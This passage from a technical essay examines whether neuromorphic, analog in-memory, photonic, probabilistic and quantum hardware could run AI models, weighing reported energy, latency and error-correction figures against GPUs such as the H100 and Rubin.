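| One L4 (a low-power GPU) | 64 | 46 ms | 19 |

IBM's headline figure, that NorthPole is 72.7 times as energy-efficient as the fastest GPU, compares NorthPole serving 28 users with an H100 serving one. With 16 users, the H100 is less efficient by a factor of nine and the L4 by a factor of 2.2, though the L4 is much slower. Appuswamy and colleagues also assumed that a GPU draws the same power however many requests it handles, which they say may understate GPUs' efficiency. NorthPole's lead in latency is more secure, since no GPU setup they tried, including groups of four, got below 2.4 ms per token.

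A year later, DeBole, Appuswamy and colleagues (2025), in *A Scalable NorthPole System with End-to-End Vertical Integration*, ran a larger model, Granite 3.3, with 8 billion weights. The model ran on 84 cards in six servers and again served 28 users. After two weeks of extra training on eight H100s, the version with four-bit weights scored as well as the original on 19 tests.

Each user received a token every 2.8 ms, or about 360 a second. The model took 65 ms to read a prompt of about 1,000 tokens, so it could read a question and write the first ten words of a spoken reply in under 100 ms. The voice assistant in the earlier example, which ran a much larger model on an H100, needed 350 ms for the same two steps.

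The energy result is much worse, at about 1 joule per token, with the six servers drawing 10 kilowatts. The cards alone, at up to 55 watts each, account for about 0.45 joules, nearly 20 times as much as with the 3-billion-weight model. One reason is that the users' keys and values also have to fit in on-chip memory, which limited the system to 28 users with 2,000 tokens of context each, or 14 with 4,000. The cards form a chain of about 80 stages, and 28 tokens, one per user, can keep only about a third of them busy.

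DeBole and colleagues give no GPU baseline, but Chung and colleagues measured 0.151 joules per token on a B200 running a model four times as large. Although the B200 was probably much slower for each user, a current GPU that serves many people can use far less energy per token than NorthPole.

DeBole and colleagues' plan for running OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b would use 440 NorthPole cards. If the number of cards grows in proportion to the model's weights, Kimi K2.6 would need about 3,700, which would fill 13 racks and draw nearly 400 kilowatts. Two GB300s can hold Kimi K2.6.

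### Multiplying with electric currents

NorthPole still moves each weight a short distance from memory to an arithmetic circuit. In-memory computing does the arithmetic inside the memory, usually in analog form.

An analog in-memory chip has a grid of wires with a small resistive cell at every crossing. It stores each weight as the conductance of a cell, which is how easily current flows through it, and applies the inputs as voltages to the row wires. The current through each cell is the voltage times the conductance (Ohm's law), and the currents flowing into a column wire add up (Kirchhoff's current law). The current at the end of each column is therefore the sum of each input times its weight, which a neural network layer has to compute.

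For example, if three rows carry 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 volts, and the cells in one column have conductances of 10, 5 and 20 microsiemens, the currents are 1, 1 and 6 microamperes, which add up to 8 microamperes at the end of the column. A grid with 1,000 rows and 1,000 columns does a million multiplications this way in one step. Conductances cannot be negative, so designers typically use a pair of cells for each weight and subtract one current from the other.

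An analog in-memory chip has to convert digital inputs to voltages, and the resulting currents back to numbers, because the rest of the computer is digital. Precise converters take up a lot of space and use a lot of energy. A large grid of memory cells does more multiplications per conversion, but its long wires distort the signals. IBM's HERMES chip has 64 such grids. Katti and colleagues list it at 9.8 trillion operations per joule when it reads its grids in one phase, and 2.5 trillion when it takes four phases for higher precision.

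**Drift.** HERMES stores weights in phase-change memory, a material that conducts well as a crystal and poorly as a glass. The glass slowly settles after writing, and its conductance falls as a small power of time. With a typical exponent of 0.05, a cell measured one minute after writing would lose about half its conductance within a year. Cells drift by different amounts, so the chip can't correct the error just by scaling up its results and needs regular recalibration or rewriting.

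**Precision.** The best cells that Katti and colleagues describe, made from aluminium scandium nitride, store three to five bits each, while commercial memories of this kind mostly store one bit per cell. Extra training only partly makes up for such imprecise weights, as Büchel and colleagues found in their tests.

In-memory chips need a separate cell for each weight, so the chip must be large enough for the entire model. Writing to a cell is slower than reading it and gradually wears it out. Katti and colleagues give a lifetime of over a billion writes for aluminium scandium nitride cells. An AI that updated every weight 100 times a second would reach a billion writes per cell in 116 days. Attention also requires frequent writes, because the keys and values change with every token.

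The most promising cells are also at an early stage. Their largest array in Katti and colleagues' review is 128 by 128 cells, enough for about 16,000 weights.

### Photonic processors

A photonic processor represents numbers by the strength of light. Each beam passes through a component that dims it according to a weight, and a detector adds up the light that arrives. One common component splits the beam in two, delays one half slightly, and recombines the halves. The delay determines how much light comes out.

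In April 2025, *Nature* published papers on two photonic processors. The one from the American company Lightmatter ran standard models, including the language model BERT and an image classifier, almost as accurately as electronic chips. Earlier photonic chips had managed only simplified tasks. Lightmatter's processor performs 65.5 trillion 16-bit operations a second on about 80 watts, or 0.8 trillion per joule. The H100, an electronic chip, performs 1.4 trillion per joule at its peak.

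The other, from Lightelligence, has more than 16,000 optical components and multiplies by a 64-by-64 matrix in as little as 3 nanoseconds. Its makers used it for optimisation problems in which each step depends on the one before, so a short delay matters more than total output.

The main obstacles for photonic chips are converting signals and supplying the weights. The weights come from electronic memory, and electronic circuits usually handle the steps between multiplications, so the processor has to convert signals between electronic and optical form at every layer. Optical components are also thousands of times as wide as transistors, which limits how many weights fit on a chip. The processor would have to fetch the rest of a large model's weights from off-chip memory, and faster multiplication would not shorten that wait.

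### Chips that use thermal noise

Probabilistic chips compute with the random, heat-driven bit flips that ordinary chips use energy to prevent. Their basic unit is a circuit that jumps at random between 0 and 1, and an input voltage sets the fraction of time it is at 1. If each unit's output shifts the input voltage of its neighbours, some patterns of 0s and 1s become more likely than others. Training adjusts the connections until the likely patterns resemble, for example, pictures of clothes. The chip then produces a new picture by running for a while and stopping.

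The start-up Extropic published the boldest estimate in October 2025. It calculated that a chip of this type could match a GPU on a simple test with tiny greyscale images, using about one ten-thousandth of the energy. The estimate came from simulations and circuit analysis. Working hardware was much smaller. For example, the company Normal Computing built a related circuit with eight noisy cells and used it to invert eight-by-eight matrices.

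Probabilistic chips would help today's language models very little, because nearly all of a model's computation goes into calculating the scores for the next token, and only the final choice of token is random. To benefit more, developers would have to replace the model itself with a network of random bits, and nobody has shown that such a network can learn language as well as current models do.

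### The case for neuromorphic hardware

*Neuromorphic Computing for Low-Power Artificial Intelligence*, an April 2026 review by Katti and colleagues, argues that conventional chips are running out of ways to save energy and that communication is their main use of energy. According to the review, the energy for moving data in a conventional computer grows with the cube of the system's size. Spreading memory among the processors reduces this growth to the square of the size. Stacking memory and processors in three dimensions could reduce it to the power of 1.5, if signals are sparse enough to keep the stack cool.

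One forecast is that analog and in-memory designs will become 10 to 100 times as efficient as the conventional chips of 2020 over the next 10 to 20 years. According to the same forecast, factories could make such chips with fairly ordinary methods, unlike quantum computers, for which large gains are expected only in the second half of the century.

The diagnosis is right about data movement, and the energy measurements for HBM support it. The claim that conventional chips are near their limit is weaker. Katti and colleagues put the minimum energy at around 100 femtojoules per operation, citing Ho and colleagues among others, but Ho and colleagues' typical estimate is about 3 femtojoules at 16 bits and 0.2 at four bits. NVIDIA's Rubin already uses about 50 femtojoules per four-bit operation at its peak.

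Katti and colleagues predict a gain of 10 to 100 times from neuromorphic chips in 10 to 20 years, which is not obviously better than what conventional chips will achieve. At their usual pace of doubling every 2.7 years, conventional chips would improve 13-fold in ten years and 170-fold in twenty. Neuromorphic chips would be clearly better only if conventional progress slowed, as it may already have done for 16-bit arithmetic, or if neuromorphic chips improved much faster than predicted.

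Their comparison with current hardware is already out of date. They list Loihi 2 at 15 trillion operations per joule and the H100 at 5.65 trillion, both with eight-bit numbers. Rubin reaches 9.7 trillion, even without the speedup from skipping zeros that the H100 figure includes. Loihi 2's lead has shrunk from a factor of 2.7 to about 1.5.

### Software and training

Developers have spent years adapting AI software to GPUs, and a new chip starts with almost none of that software. Abreu and colleagues had to rebuild routine operations by hand for Loihi 2. For example, language models regularly divide a layer's values by a measure of their overall size. Each neuron on Loihi 2 can access only its own state, so the chip needs extra neurons to collect and sum the squares of all the values. The chip also has no built-in square root, so they wrote one using a small table of starting guesses and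 five rounds of correction.

Spiking networks are also hard to train. The standard method, backpropagation, calculates how a slight change in each weight would change the error. But a spiking neuron either fires or does not, so a slight change usually has no effect, and the calculation gives no indication of how to adjust the weights. Researchers work around this by treating the neuron during training as if it responded smoothly. This works for many tasks, but the training usually runs on GPUs, where simulating many time steps is slow.

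The brain evidently learns without backpropagation. *The brain as a blueprint* (Etter, 2025) reviews learning rules that might be closer to the brain's. One of them, feedback alignment, sends errors back through fixed random connections instead of exact copies of the forward ones, and works surprisingly well on various tasks. A rule that needed only local information would suit neuromorphic chips very well, because each processor could update its own weights. But backpropagation still gives the best results, and Etter notes that the brain's rule remains unknown.

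Brain-inspired methods can also improve how AI models run on GPUs. The Chinese Academy of Sciences' SpikingBrain models use them to process long texts faster, and the largest first-generation model has 76 billion weights. *SpikingBrain explained* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that the researchers trained models on Chinese GPUs and ran the biggest speed tests of version 2.0 on data-centre GPUs. Any gains from such methods on GPUs raise the baseline that a specialised chip has to beat.

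Many demonstrations on neuromorphic hardware are too small to show whether it could run general AI in real time. Neuroscience News' *Neuromorphic Chip Decodes Brain’s Emotion Waves* (2026) describes a spiking design that classifies emotions from brain waves in 18 microseconds, using 97.5% less energy than standard neural networks. The energy saving could be valuable in a wearable device, but the speed is hardly needed because brain waves take milliseconds to change.

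### What they could run first

Katti and colleagues expect neuromorphic chips to succeed first in sensors and robots, with models trained elsewhere. They think such chips are unlikely to work beside GPUs in data-centre racks soon. This forecast seems right for spiking chips. Loihi has already controlled a small drone, from camera to motors, and a SpiNNaker machine has recognised routes through vegetation with a method based on how ants navigate.

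Spiking chips are probably best suited to continuous watching and listening. Some cameras send signals only from pixels whose brightness has changed, so when the scene is still, a spiking chip connected to one does almost no computing. The chip could turn on a larger model when something happens. If the larger model were needed for only one second in twenty, its average computing for video would fall by a factor of 20, but the machine would still need to run it at full speed during that second.

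Fast motor control is another candidate, because the models are small. The 80 million weights of Figure's fast Helix model would fit on a single NorthPole chip at one byte each, or on about seven Loihi 2 chips if the weights were packed as tightly as in Abreu and colleagues' experiment. But Loihi 2 took about 1 ms for each block of the language model, and Helix has only 5 ms for each update, so the network could not be very deep. Saving energy would also matter less in a humanoid than in a small sensor, because a humanoid's motors probably use most of the battery.

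In conversation, chips like NorthPole could run a small model that answers immediately while a larger model prepares a fuller reply. Like chips with fixed weights, analog in-memory chips suit the parts of a system that rarely change, if their cells become reliable enough.

The large model that reasons and plans is likely to be the last to move to these chips. It has the most weights, and these chips are weakest with large numbers of weights. A data centre can also share the model among many users, which is how GPUs run most efficiently.

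## What quantum computers could contribute

Neuromorphic, analog and photonic chips use different hardware to do roughly the same calculations as an ordinary accelerator. A quantum computer uses different basic operations, and for some problems it needs far fewer of them. But each operation is much slower, and few of those problems resemble what a language model does.

### Qubits, interference and measurement

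An ordinary bit is either 0 or 1. A quantum bit, or qubit, has two numbers called amplitudes, one for 0 and one for 1, and they can be negative. Measuring the qubit gives 0 or 1, each with a probability equal to the square of its amplitude, and destroys the original amplitudes.

A group of *n* qubits has 2^*n* amplitudes, one for every possible string of *n* bits. A group of 300 qubits has more amplitudes than there are atoms in the observable universe, and a single operation can change every amplitude. But a measurement returns only one string. If a quantum computer tried every answer to a problem at once and then measured its qubits, it would get a random answer, which is no better than guessing.

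Useful quantum algorithms depend on interference. If a calculation can reach the same result in two ways, the amplitudes of the two ways add, so they can strengthen or cancel each other. For example, one common operation turns a qubit that is certainly 0 into an equal superposition of 0 and 1. If the computer repeats the operation, the two ways of reaching 1 have amplitudes of +0.5 and −0.5, which cancel. The two ways of reaching 0 have amplitudes of +0.5 each, which add to 1, so the qubit is certainly 0 again. A useful algorithm has to make the wrong answers cancel, and researchers know how to do this only for certain kinds of problem.

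According to the workshop report *Roadblocks and Opportunities in Quantum Algorithms* (2025), quantum computers are unlikely ever to perform basic operations faster than ordinary ones. Any advantage must therefore come from needing fewer operations.

### Search, linear algebra and trained circuits

Suppose exactly one of a million possible plans works, and a program can check any plan, but a failed check gives no information about the others. An ordinary computer needs 500,000 checks on average. Grover's algorithm, published in 1996, needs about 785. In each round, it flips the sign of the correct plan's amplitude and then uses interference to increase that amplitude. Its number of checks grows with the square root of the number of plans, which is called a quadratic speed-up. *The relativized BQP vs. PH problem (1993-2018)* credits Bennett, Bernstein, Brassard and Vazirani with the proof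 that no quantum algorithm can do fundamentally better at this task.

The main limitation of Grover's algorithm is that the quantum computer has to run the checks itself, one after another. The algorithm also gains less from being divided among machines. Using 100 machines makes it only 10 times as fast, while an ordinary search becomes 100 times as fast.

Quantum linear algebra could offer much larger speed-ups. The best-known algorithm, HHL, is named after Harrow, Hassidim and Lloyd, who published it in 2009. For suitable systems of equations, its running time grows with the logarithm of the number of unknowns, whereas an ordinary computer needs at least one step per unknown just to write down the answer. HHL avoids those steps by storing the answer in the amplitudes of qubits. Twenty qubits can hold a million unknowns, but measuring them returns only 20 bits. Reading all the unknowns would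 take at least tens of thousands of runs, so HHL is useful only if a summary, such as an average, is enough. Loading the equations from ordinary memory can also take longer than solving them on an ordinary computer.

Some speed-ups disappeared when researchers found better ordinary algorithms. In 2016 Kerenidis and Prakash published a quantum algorithm for recommending products to customers that was exponentially faster than any ordinary algorithm then known. It assumed that the customer data was already stored in a structure from which a quantum computer could quickly prepare amplitudes. In 2018 Ewin Tang showed that the same structure lets an ordinary computer quickly take a small random sample of the data, favouring the largest entries. If the customers' tastes follow a few broad patterns, this sample is enough to make equally good recommendations. Tang's algorithm is slower than the quantum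 one, but not exponentially slower. Tang and others then did the same for several more quantum machine-learning algorithms. HHL kept its speed-up because it also works on equations without such broad patterns.

A trained quantum circuit is the closest quantum equivalent of a neural network. It has adjustable settings instead of weights, and an ordinary computer tunes them to reduce the error. No general speed-up is known. Researchers hope such circuits can represent patterns that ordinary networks cannot.

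Quantum circuits with adjustable settings are hard to train because the training signal can vanish. McClean and colleagues showed in 2018 that in large random circuits, the typical effect of changing one setting shrinks exponentially with the number of qubits. Each run returns random 0s and 1s, so detecting an effect half as large takes four times as many runs. With 50 qubits, a single adjustment could require about 2^50, or 10^15, runs, which would take more than 300 years at 10 microseconds per run. Some circuit designs avoid the problem, but Cerezo and colleagues argued in 2023 that ordinary computers can simulate many of those.

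Even with a strong signal, training a quantum circuit would be slow, because the standard method needs separate runs for every setting. An ordinary network needs only one backward pass to work out how to change all its weights.

### Why a quadratic speed-up is too small

Hoefler, Häner and Troyer (2023), in *Disentangling Hype from Practicality*, calculated when a quadratic speed-up would make a quantum computer faster than an ordinary one. They assumed a future quantum computer with 10,000 logical qubits (error-corrected qubits, each made from many physical ones) that takes 10 µs per operation. They compared it with a single ordinary chip designed for one task, with as many transistors as NVIDIA's A100, an accelerator from 2020.

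The quantum computer takes 2 ms to do one 16-bit multiplication, which requires 200 operations in a row. It has room for 21 multipliers, so it does about 10,500 multiplications a second. The ordinary chip does 5.5×10^14 a second, 52 billion times as many.

Suppose that a quantum algorithm has to evaluate some function N times, that an ordinary algorithm has to evaluate it N² times, and that each evaluation takes a single multiplication:

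1. The quantum computer takes N ÷ 10,500 seconds.
2. The ordinary chip takes N² ÷ (5.5×10^14) seconds.
3. The two times are equal when N is 52 billion.
4. At that point, both machines have been running for 5 million seconds, or 58 days.

For any smaller problem, the ordinary chip finishes first. The break-even time also grows in proportion to the number of multiplications in the function. If someone searched for a good plan with Grover's algorithm and used Llama 3.1 70B to score each candidate plan in a single pass, each pass would take 70 billion multiplications and the break-even time would be 11 billion years.

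Hoefler and colleagues put the longest acceptable break-even time at about two weeks. Within that limit, a quadratic speed-up would allow only a fifth of a multiplication per evaluation. A cubic speed-up would allow 45,800 multiplications, and a quartic one 2.8 million. They conclude that a useful quantum algorithm needs at least a cubic or quartic speed-up, and preferably an exponential one.

Most of their assumptions favour the quantum computer: additions take no time, any two qubits can interact directly, and the comparison is with one chip. Against a single Rubin, which does about 2×10^15 16-bit multiplications a second, the break-even time rises from 58 days to seven months. The break-even time falls with the square of the quantum hardware's speed, so hardware 100 times as fast would cut the 58 days for one multiplication per evaluation to eight minutes. The search with Llama would still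 take over a million years to break even.

### Loading the weights of a language model

A quantum computer would also be slow to load a language model. Hoefler and colleagues assume that loading one bit takes one operation on one qubit. With 10,000 qubits and 10 µs per operation, the machine could load at most a billion bits a second.

At one byte per weight, Llama 3.1 70B takes up 560 billion bits, so loading it into the imagined quantum computer would take 560 seconds. An H100 fetches the same weights in less than 0.03 seconds. The quantum computer couldn't store the weights between passes, because 10,000 qubits can hold only 10,000 ordinary bits, or 1.25 kilobytes. It would have to reload them for every token, as an ordinary chip does, so a 300-token answer would take almost two days.

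In principle, the amplitudes of 37 qubits could store all 70 billion weights. But setting that many arbitrary amplitudes takes about one operation per weight, and the first measurement destroys them. Quantum computers therefore suit problems that need little data and a lot of computing, whereas a language model answering one user needs a lot of data and only two operations per weight.

### Correcting errors

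Nobody has built a machine with 10,000 logical qubits. *Quantum error correction below the surface code threshold* (Google Quantum AI, 2024) reports that the best large machines make an error in about one in 1,000 operations on pairs of qubits, while many applications need fewer than one in 10 billion.

A quantum error-correcting code spreads one logical qubit over many physical ones. It cannot use a majority vote among copies, because a machine cannot copy an unknown qubit, and measuring the qubit would destroy its state. The computer repeatedly checks whether the number of 1s in each small group of neighbouring qubits is even or odd, and runs a similar check for flipped signs. The results reveal errors without revealing the stored information. A program on an ordinary computer, called a decoder, works out which errors most likely caused these results.

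As with unreliable logic gates, this works only below a threshold error rate. In the surface code, which arranges its qubits in a square grid, the error rate per round of checks is proportional to:

(physical error rate ÷ threshold)^((d + 1) ÷ 2)

Here d is the code's distance, and the code needs 2d² − 1 physical qubits. If physical errors are at half the threshold rate, raising d by 2 halves the logical error rate. If they are above the threshold, a larger code increases the logical error rate.

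Google's Willow chip provided the first clear demonstration of quantum error correction below the threshold. It has 105 physical qubits, and Google used 101 of them for one logical qubit with a code distance of 7. Each increase of 2 in the distance reduced the logical error rate by a factor of 2.14, and the largest code had an error rate of 0.143% per round of correction. The logical qubit lasted 291 µs on average, 2.4 times as long as the best physical qubit on the chip.

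The decoder also has to work in real time. Willow-type chips finish a round of checks every 1.1 µs. If the decoder needed 1.2 µs per round, it would be a tenth of a second behind after a million rounds, and the delay would keep growing. Google tested a real-time decoder on a smaller code, with a distance of 5, on a 72-qubit chip. It kept up for a million rounds, with an average delay of 63 µs. For the distance-7 results, Google used slower decoders after the experiment. Even a constant delay matters, because some logical operations have to wait for the decoder. A delay of 63 µs is six times as long as Hoefler and colleagues allow for a whole operation. Special hardware can be faster. *Real-Time Quantum Error Correction System Stack* (2026) lists a decoder by the companies Riverlane and Rigetti that takes less than 1 µs.

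Google also found errors that larger codes did not remove. About once an hour, a burst of errors hit roughly 30 neighbouring qubits at once. In tests of a simpler code, these bursts kept the error rate from falling below about one in 10 billion rounds, and Google did not know what caused them.

### Results and roadmaps of 2026

In October 2026 the company Quantinuum reported much lower error rates on Helios, a machine whose qubits are charged barium atoms held in a trap. In *Quantum error correction well below the color code threshold*, Lavasani, Reed and colleagues (2026) used a different code, which works well when any two qubits can interact.

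| | Willow (2024) | Helios (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Physical qubits in the largest logical qubit | 101 | 73 |
| Logical error rate per round | 0.143% | 0.0005% |
| Error reduction for each increase of 2 in distance | 2.14 times | 12 times |
| Time per round | 1.1 µs | probably a few ms |
| Physical qubits for an error rate of 10^-10, if the trend continued | about 5,200 | about 430 |

The last row extends each machine's trend far beyond the measurements. Bursts like those on Google's chips could interrupt these trends, and the Helios error rate is based on only three failures in 29,000 runs of 20 rounds each. At these rates, Hoefler and colleagues' 10,000 logical qubits would take 52 million physical qubits of Willow's quality but only 4.3 million of Helios's.

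Helios is accurate but slow. Lavasani and colleagues report that their neural-network decoders take a few hundred microseconds per round, about a tenth of the time the machine takes to produce the results, which implies rounds of a few milliseconds. Ivezic's *Quantinuum Color Code on Helios* (2026) calls speed the machine's main constraint now. If each logical operation took 1 ms instead of 10 µs, Hoefler and colleagues' 58 days would become 1,600 years.

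Other groups have made logical qubits smaller or performed operations on them. *Experimental validation of a compact fault-tolerant architecture for trapped ions* (2026) describes a code that fits two logical qubits into a block of 20 physical ones on Helios, with errors of about 0.005% per round. *Surface code logical operations on a superconducting quantum processor* (2026) demonstrates several basic logical operations on a 107-qubit chip. *A superconducting surface-code processor with lattice-surgery logical operations* (2026) connects two small logical qubits and leaves larger codes and real-time decoding to future work.

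These basic operations are not enough, because an ordinary computer can efficiently simulate any program that uses nothing else. The missing operation requires specially prepared qubits called magic states. In Hoefler and colleagues' design, making them takes up about nine-tenths of the space in each multiplier. In *Magic state cultivation on a superconducting quantum processor*, Rosenfeld, Gidney and colleagues (2025) tested a method that needs fewer resources, which checks each state as it forms and discards the bad ones. It reduced errors by a factor of 40, to about one in 10,000, and kept 8% of attempts. If magic states took up no space, the imagined computer could fit almost ten times as many multipliers. Its search with Llama would then break even after 120 million years instead of 11 billion.

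Programs on logical qubits are still tiny. Quantum.world's *The Daily · Saturday 21 November 2026* (2026) reports that Quantinuum and the bank JPMorganChase ran HHL and an optimisation algorithm on error-corrected qubits. Their largest optimisation run used 12 logical qubits, made from 97 physical ones, and parts of the computation had no protection against errors.

Quantum computers may already outperform ordinary ones at tasks chosen to show an advantage. In July 2026 IBM and the University of Chicago announced such an advantage for a 70-qubit circuit that ran in about 15 minutes and produced random samples. *Sampling hard circuits with verifiably high fidelity* (2026) describes how they proved a minimum quality for the samples by detecting errors and discarding bad runs. But *Classical sampling of verifiable graph-state quantum advantage experiments* (2026) reports that researchers soon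 used ordinary computers to calculate the exact probabilities of all the samples from the first 70-qubit circuit. The samples have no obvious use in AI.

IBM has published one of the most detailed roadmaps for quantum computing. Its upcoming Nighthawk r3 processor is designed to execute 10,000 operations (Dotson, 2026). The roadmap also includes a 520-qubit Nighthawk processor and a plan to connect two next-generation processors in 2027 (Ramesh, 2026). In August, IBM joined two refrigerated modules into one cold environment (IBM, 2026), a step towards Starling, an error-corrected computer planned for 2029. *IBM Targets 2029 Starling System With About 200 Logical Qubits* (EconoTimes) gives Starling's target as 100 million operations. At 200 operations per multiplication, a program that used all 100 million could do 500,000 multiplications, half of what one small neural-network layer with a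 million weights needs for a single pass.

### Problems without special structure

The largest known quantum speed-ups exploit special patterns. Shor's algorithm, for example, factors a large number by finding the interval at which a related sequence repeats. A 2009 conjecture by Scott Aaronson and Andris Ambainis implies that exponential savings like this are impossible for yes-or-no questions about random data. In November 2026 the start-up Physical Superintelligence (PSI) announced a proof of the conjecture, which its research system found while running an unreleased Anthropic model.

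The theorem concerns the number of reads a computer needs to answer a question about a long string of bits. An ordinary computer reads one bit at a time, while a quantum computer can spread a single read over many positions. PSI's *A proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture* (2026) explains why this can't save exponentially many reads on most strings:

1. If a quantum computer reads the string T times, its probability of answering "yes" is a polynomial in the bits of the string. Each term multiplies at most 2T bits.
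2. The new theorem states that if the value of such a polynomial varies noticeably, at least one bit has a noticeable influence on it, however long the string is.
3. An ordinary computer can therefore read the most influential bit, put its value into the polynomial, and repeat until the result hardly varies. What remains is a good estimate of the quantum computer's probability of answering "yes".

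PSI gives the example polynomial 0.1 + 0.5x₄ + 0.2x₁x₂ + 0.1x₃ for the probability that the quantum computer answers yes. Bit 4 has by far the most influence. If it is 1, the probability is between 0.6 and 0.9, so an ordinary computer can predict after one read that the quantum computer will probably answer yes. In general, for all but a small fraction of strings, the number of ordinary reads grows at most as a fixed power of T.

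Some people took the result to mean much more. The machine-learning researcher Pedro Domingos wrote that "the dream of quantum supremacy is dead". Aaronson (2026), in *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)*, replies that the theorem rules out only a kind of speed-up that most experts already doubted. The theorem doesn't affect Shor's algorithm, whose input is highly regular, or the simulation of physics and chemistry. It also doesn't cover problems that need more than a yes-or-no answer. In 2022 Yamakawa and Zhandry found a search problem on random data for which a quantum computer has an exponential advantage. Smaller speed-ups, such as that of Grover's algorithm, also remain possible.

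For AI, the theorem rules out exponential savings on yes-or-no questions about arbitrary data. Text, pictures and sound have patterns, and the theorem leaves open whether a quantum computer could exploit them. But no one has shown that these patterns include the kind of hidden regularity that Shor's algorithm needs, and ordinary neural networks already exploit many of them.

### Chemistry, materials and data for AI

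Quantum computers are most promising for simulating other quantum systems. An ordinary computer needs exponentially many numbers to represent the interacting electrons in a molecule exactly. Even 50 particles with two states each have 2^50 amplitudes, which take up 18 petabytes at 16 bytes each. A quantum computer could represent the same system with 50 logical qubits.

This kind of problem also avoids the difficulties of loading and reading data. The input can be as short as a list of atoms and their positions, and the result may be a single number, such as the molecule's energy. Hoefler and colleagues consider chemistry and materials science the most promising applications.

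Quantum computers could help AI indirectly. A quantum computer could calculate accurate energies for thousands of difficult molecules, and an ordinary neural network could learn from the results to predict the energies of millions more. The quantum computer would do its work before training, so it would not have to meet any real-time deadline. A general AI could also use a quantum computer as a tool, as a chemist sends a calculation to a supercomputer and waits for the result. Quantum calculations could also help find better materials, which could eventually improve the chips that run AI.

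The size of the advantage is uncertain. Ordinary methods already work well for many molecules, and Lee and colleagues argued in 2023 that evidence for an exponential advantage across chemistry was still lacking. Finding a system's lowest-energy state can be hard even for a quantum computer. *The vast world of quantum advantage* (2025) describes the more modest task of cooling a system until small changes no longer lower its energy. A quantum computer can do this efficiently, but an ordinary one can do so only if ordinary computers can efficiently do everything that quantum computers can.

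Quantum computers also have a proven advantage in learning from quantum data. Huang and colleagues showed in 2022 that a quantum computer can learn certain properties of a physical system from exponentially fewer experiments if it stores several copies of the system's state and measures them together. They tested this with up to 40 qubits. This could help a scientific AI that studies materials through quantum sensors. For ordinary data, Liu, Arunachalam and Temme proved an advantage in 2021, but only for artificial data built around a problem that Shor's methods solve, and assuming that ordinary computers cannot solve it.

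*Strategic Plan for Neutral Atom Quantum Computation* (2026) estimates that the first practical advantages will need 10^6 to 10^9 operations, and that broad advantages in chemistry and materials will need 10^9 to 10^12. Starling's 10^8 operations would fall in the first range. Speed matters again in the second range, where 10^12 operations run one after another would take 116 days at 10 µs each and 32 years at 1 ms.

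In their April 2026 review of neuromorphic computing, Katti and colleagues are much less optimistic than IBM. They think large benefits from quantum computing are unlikely before the second half of the century. Energy efficiency might then improve by a factor of 10,000 to a million, but only for narrow classes of algorithms and after breakthroughs in error correction and manufacturing.

That date looks too late for the first useful results in chemistry. Helios reduced errors 12-fold per step two years after Willow reduced them 2.14-fold, and a programme run by DARPA, the US military's research agency, is now testing whether several companies' designs can work. IBM entered the third phase of that programme in October (IBM, 2026). But company roadmaps are targets, and a machine that solves a few chemistry problems in 2030 would not yet bring large benefits. The forecast that only narrow classes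 of algorithms will benefit is better supported, since nothing in the roadmaps would help a language model produce its next token.

### Does the brain compute quantum-mechanically?

If the brain were a quantum computer, estimates of its computing power based on counting spikes could be far too low. In the best-known theory of this kind, the physicist Roger Penrose and the anaesthetist Stuart Hameroff propose that quantum states in microtubules, tiny protein tubes inside cells, play a central part in consciousness.

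The physicist Max Tegmark calculated in 2000 that such states would not last long enough in the brain. The brain is warm and wet, and each collision with a nearby molecule or ion disturbs a quantum state much as a measurement does. Tegmark estimated that these states last between 10^-20 and 10^-13 seconds, while the brain's signals take a thousandth to a tenth of a second, at least ten billion times as long.

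Hagan, Hameroff and Tuszyński replied in 2002 that Tegmark had modelled a different kind of state from the one in the theory. They calculated that the theory's state would last 10^-5 to 10^-4 seconds, and suggested that the structure of the surrounding fluid might extend this to a tenth of a second. Others point out that some warm living things probably use quantum effects. Birds, for example, may sense the Earth's magnetic field through pairs of electrons whose quantum states last for microseconds. In 2015 the physicist Matthew Fisher proposed that the brain might instead use the nuclei of phosphorus atoms, which are better shielded from their surroundings.

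These replies weaken Tegmark's numbers more than his conclusion. A quantum state that lasted long enough would also have to perform a useful calculation and affect when neurons fire, and no experiment has shown this in a brain. Even the revised estimate of 10^-4 seconds is only about as long as a physical qubit lasts on Google's Willow chip. Google needed 101 of these qubits, cooled close to absolute zero, to preserve one logical qubit for 291 µs.

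A quantum computer would not meet the requirements of Penrose's theory. Penrose argues that human mathematical understanding goes beyond anything a computer can do, and a standard quantum computer can calculate only what an ordinary one could, given enough time. His argument has become harder to defend now that AI models on ordinary chips prove theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for years, including the one about the limits of quantum computers.
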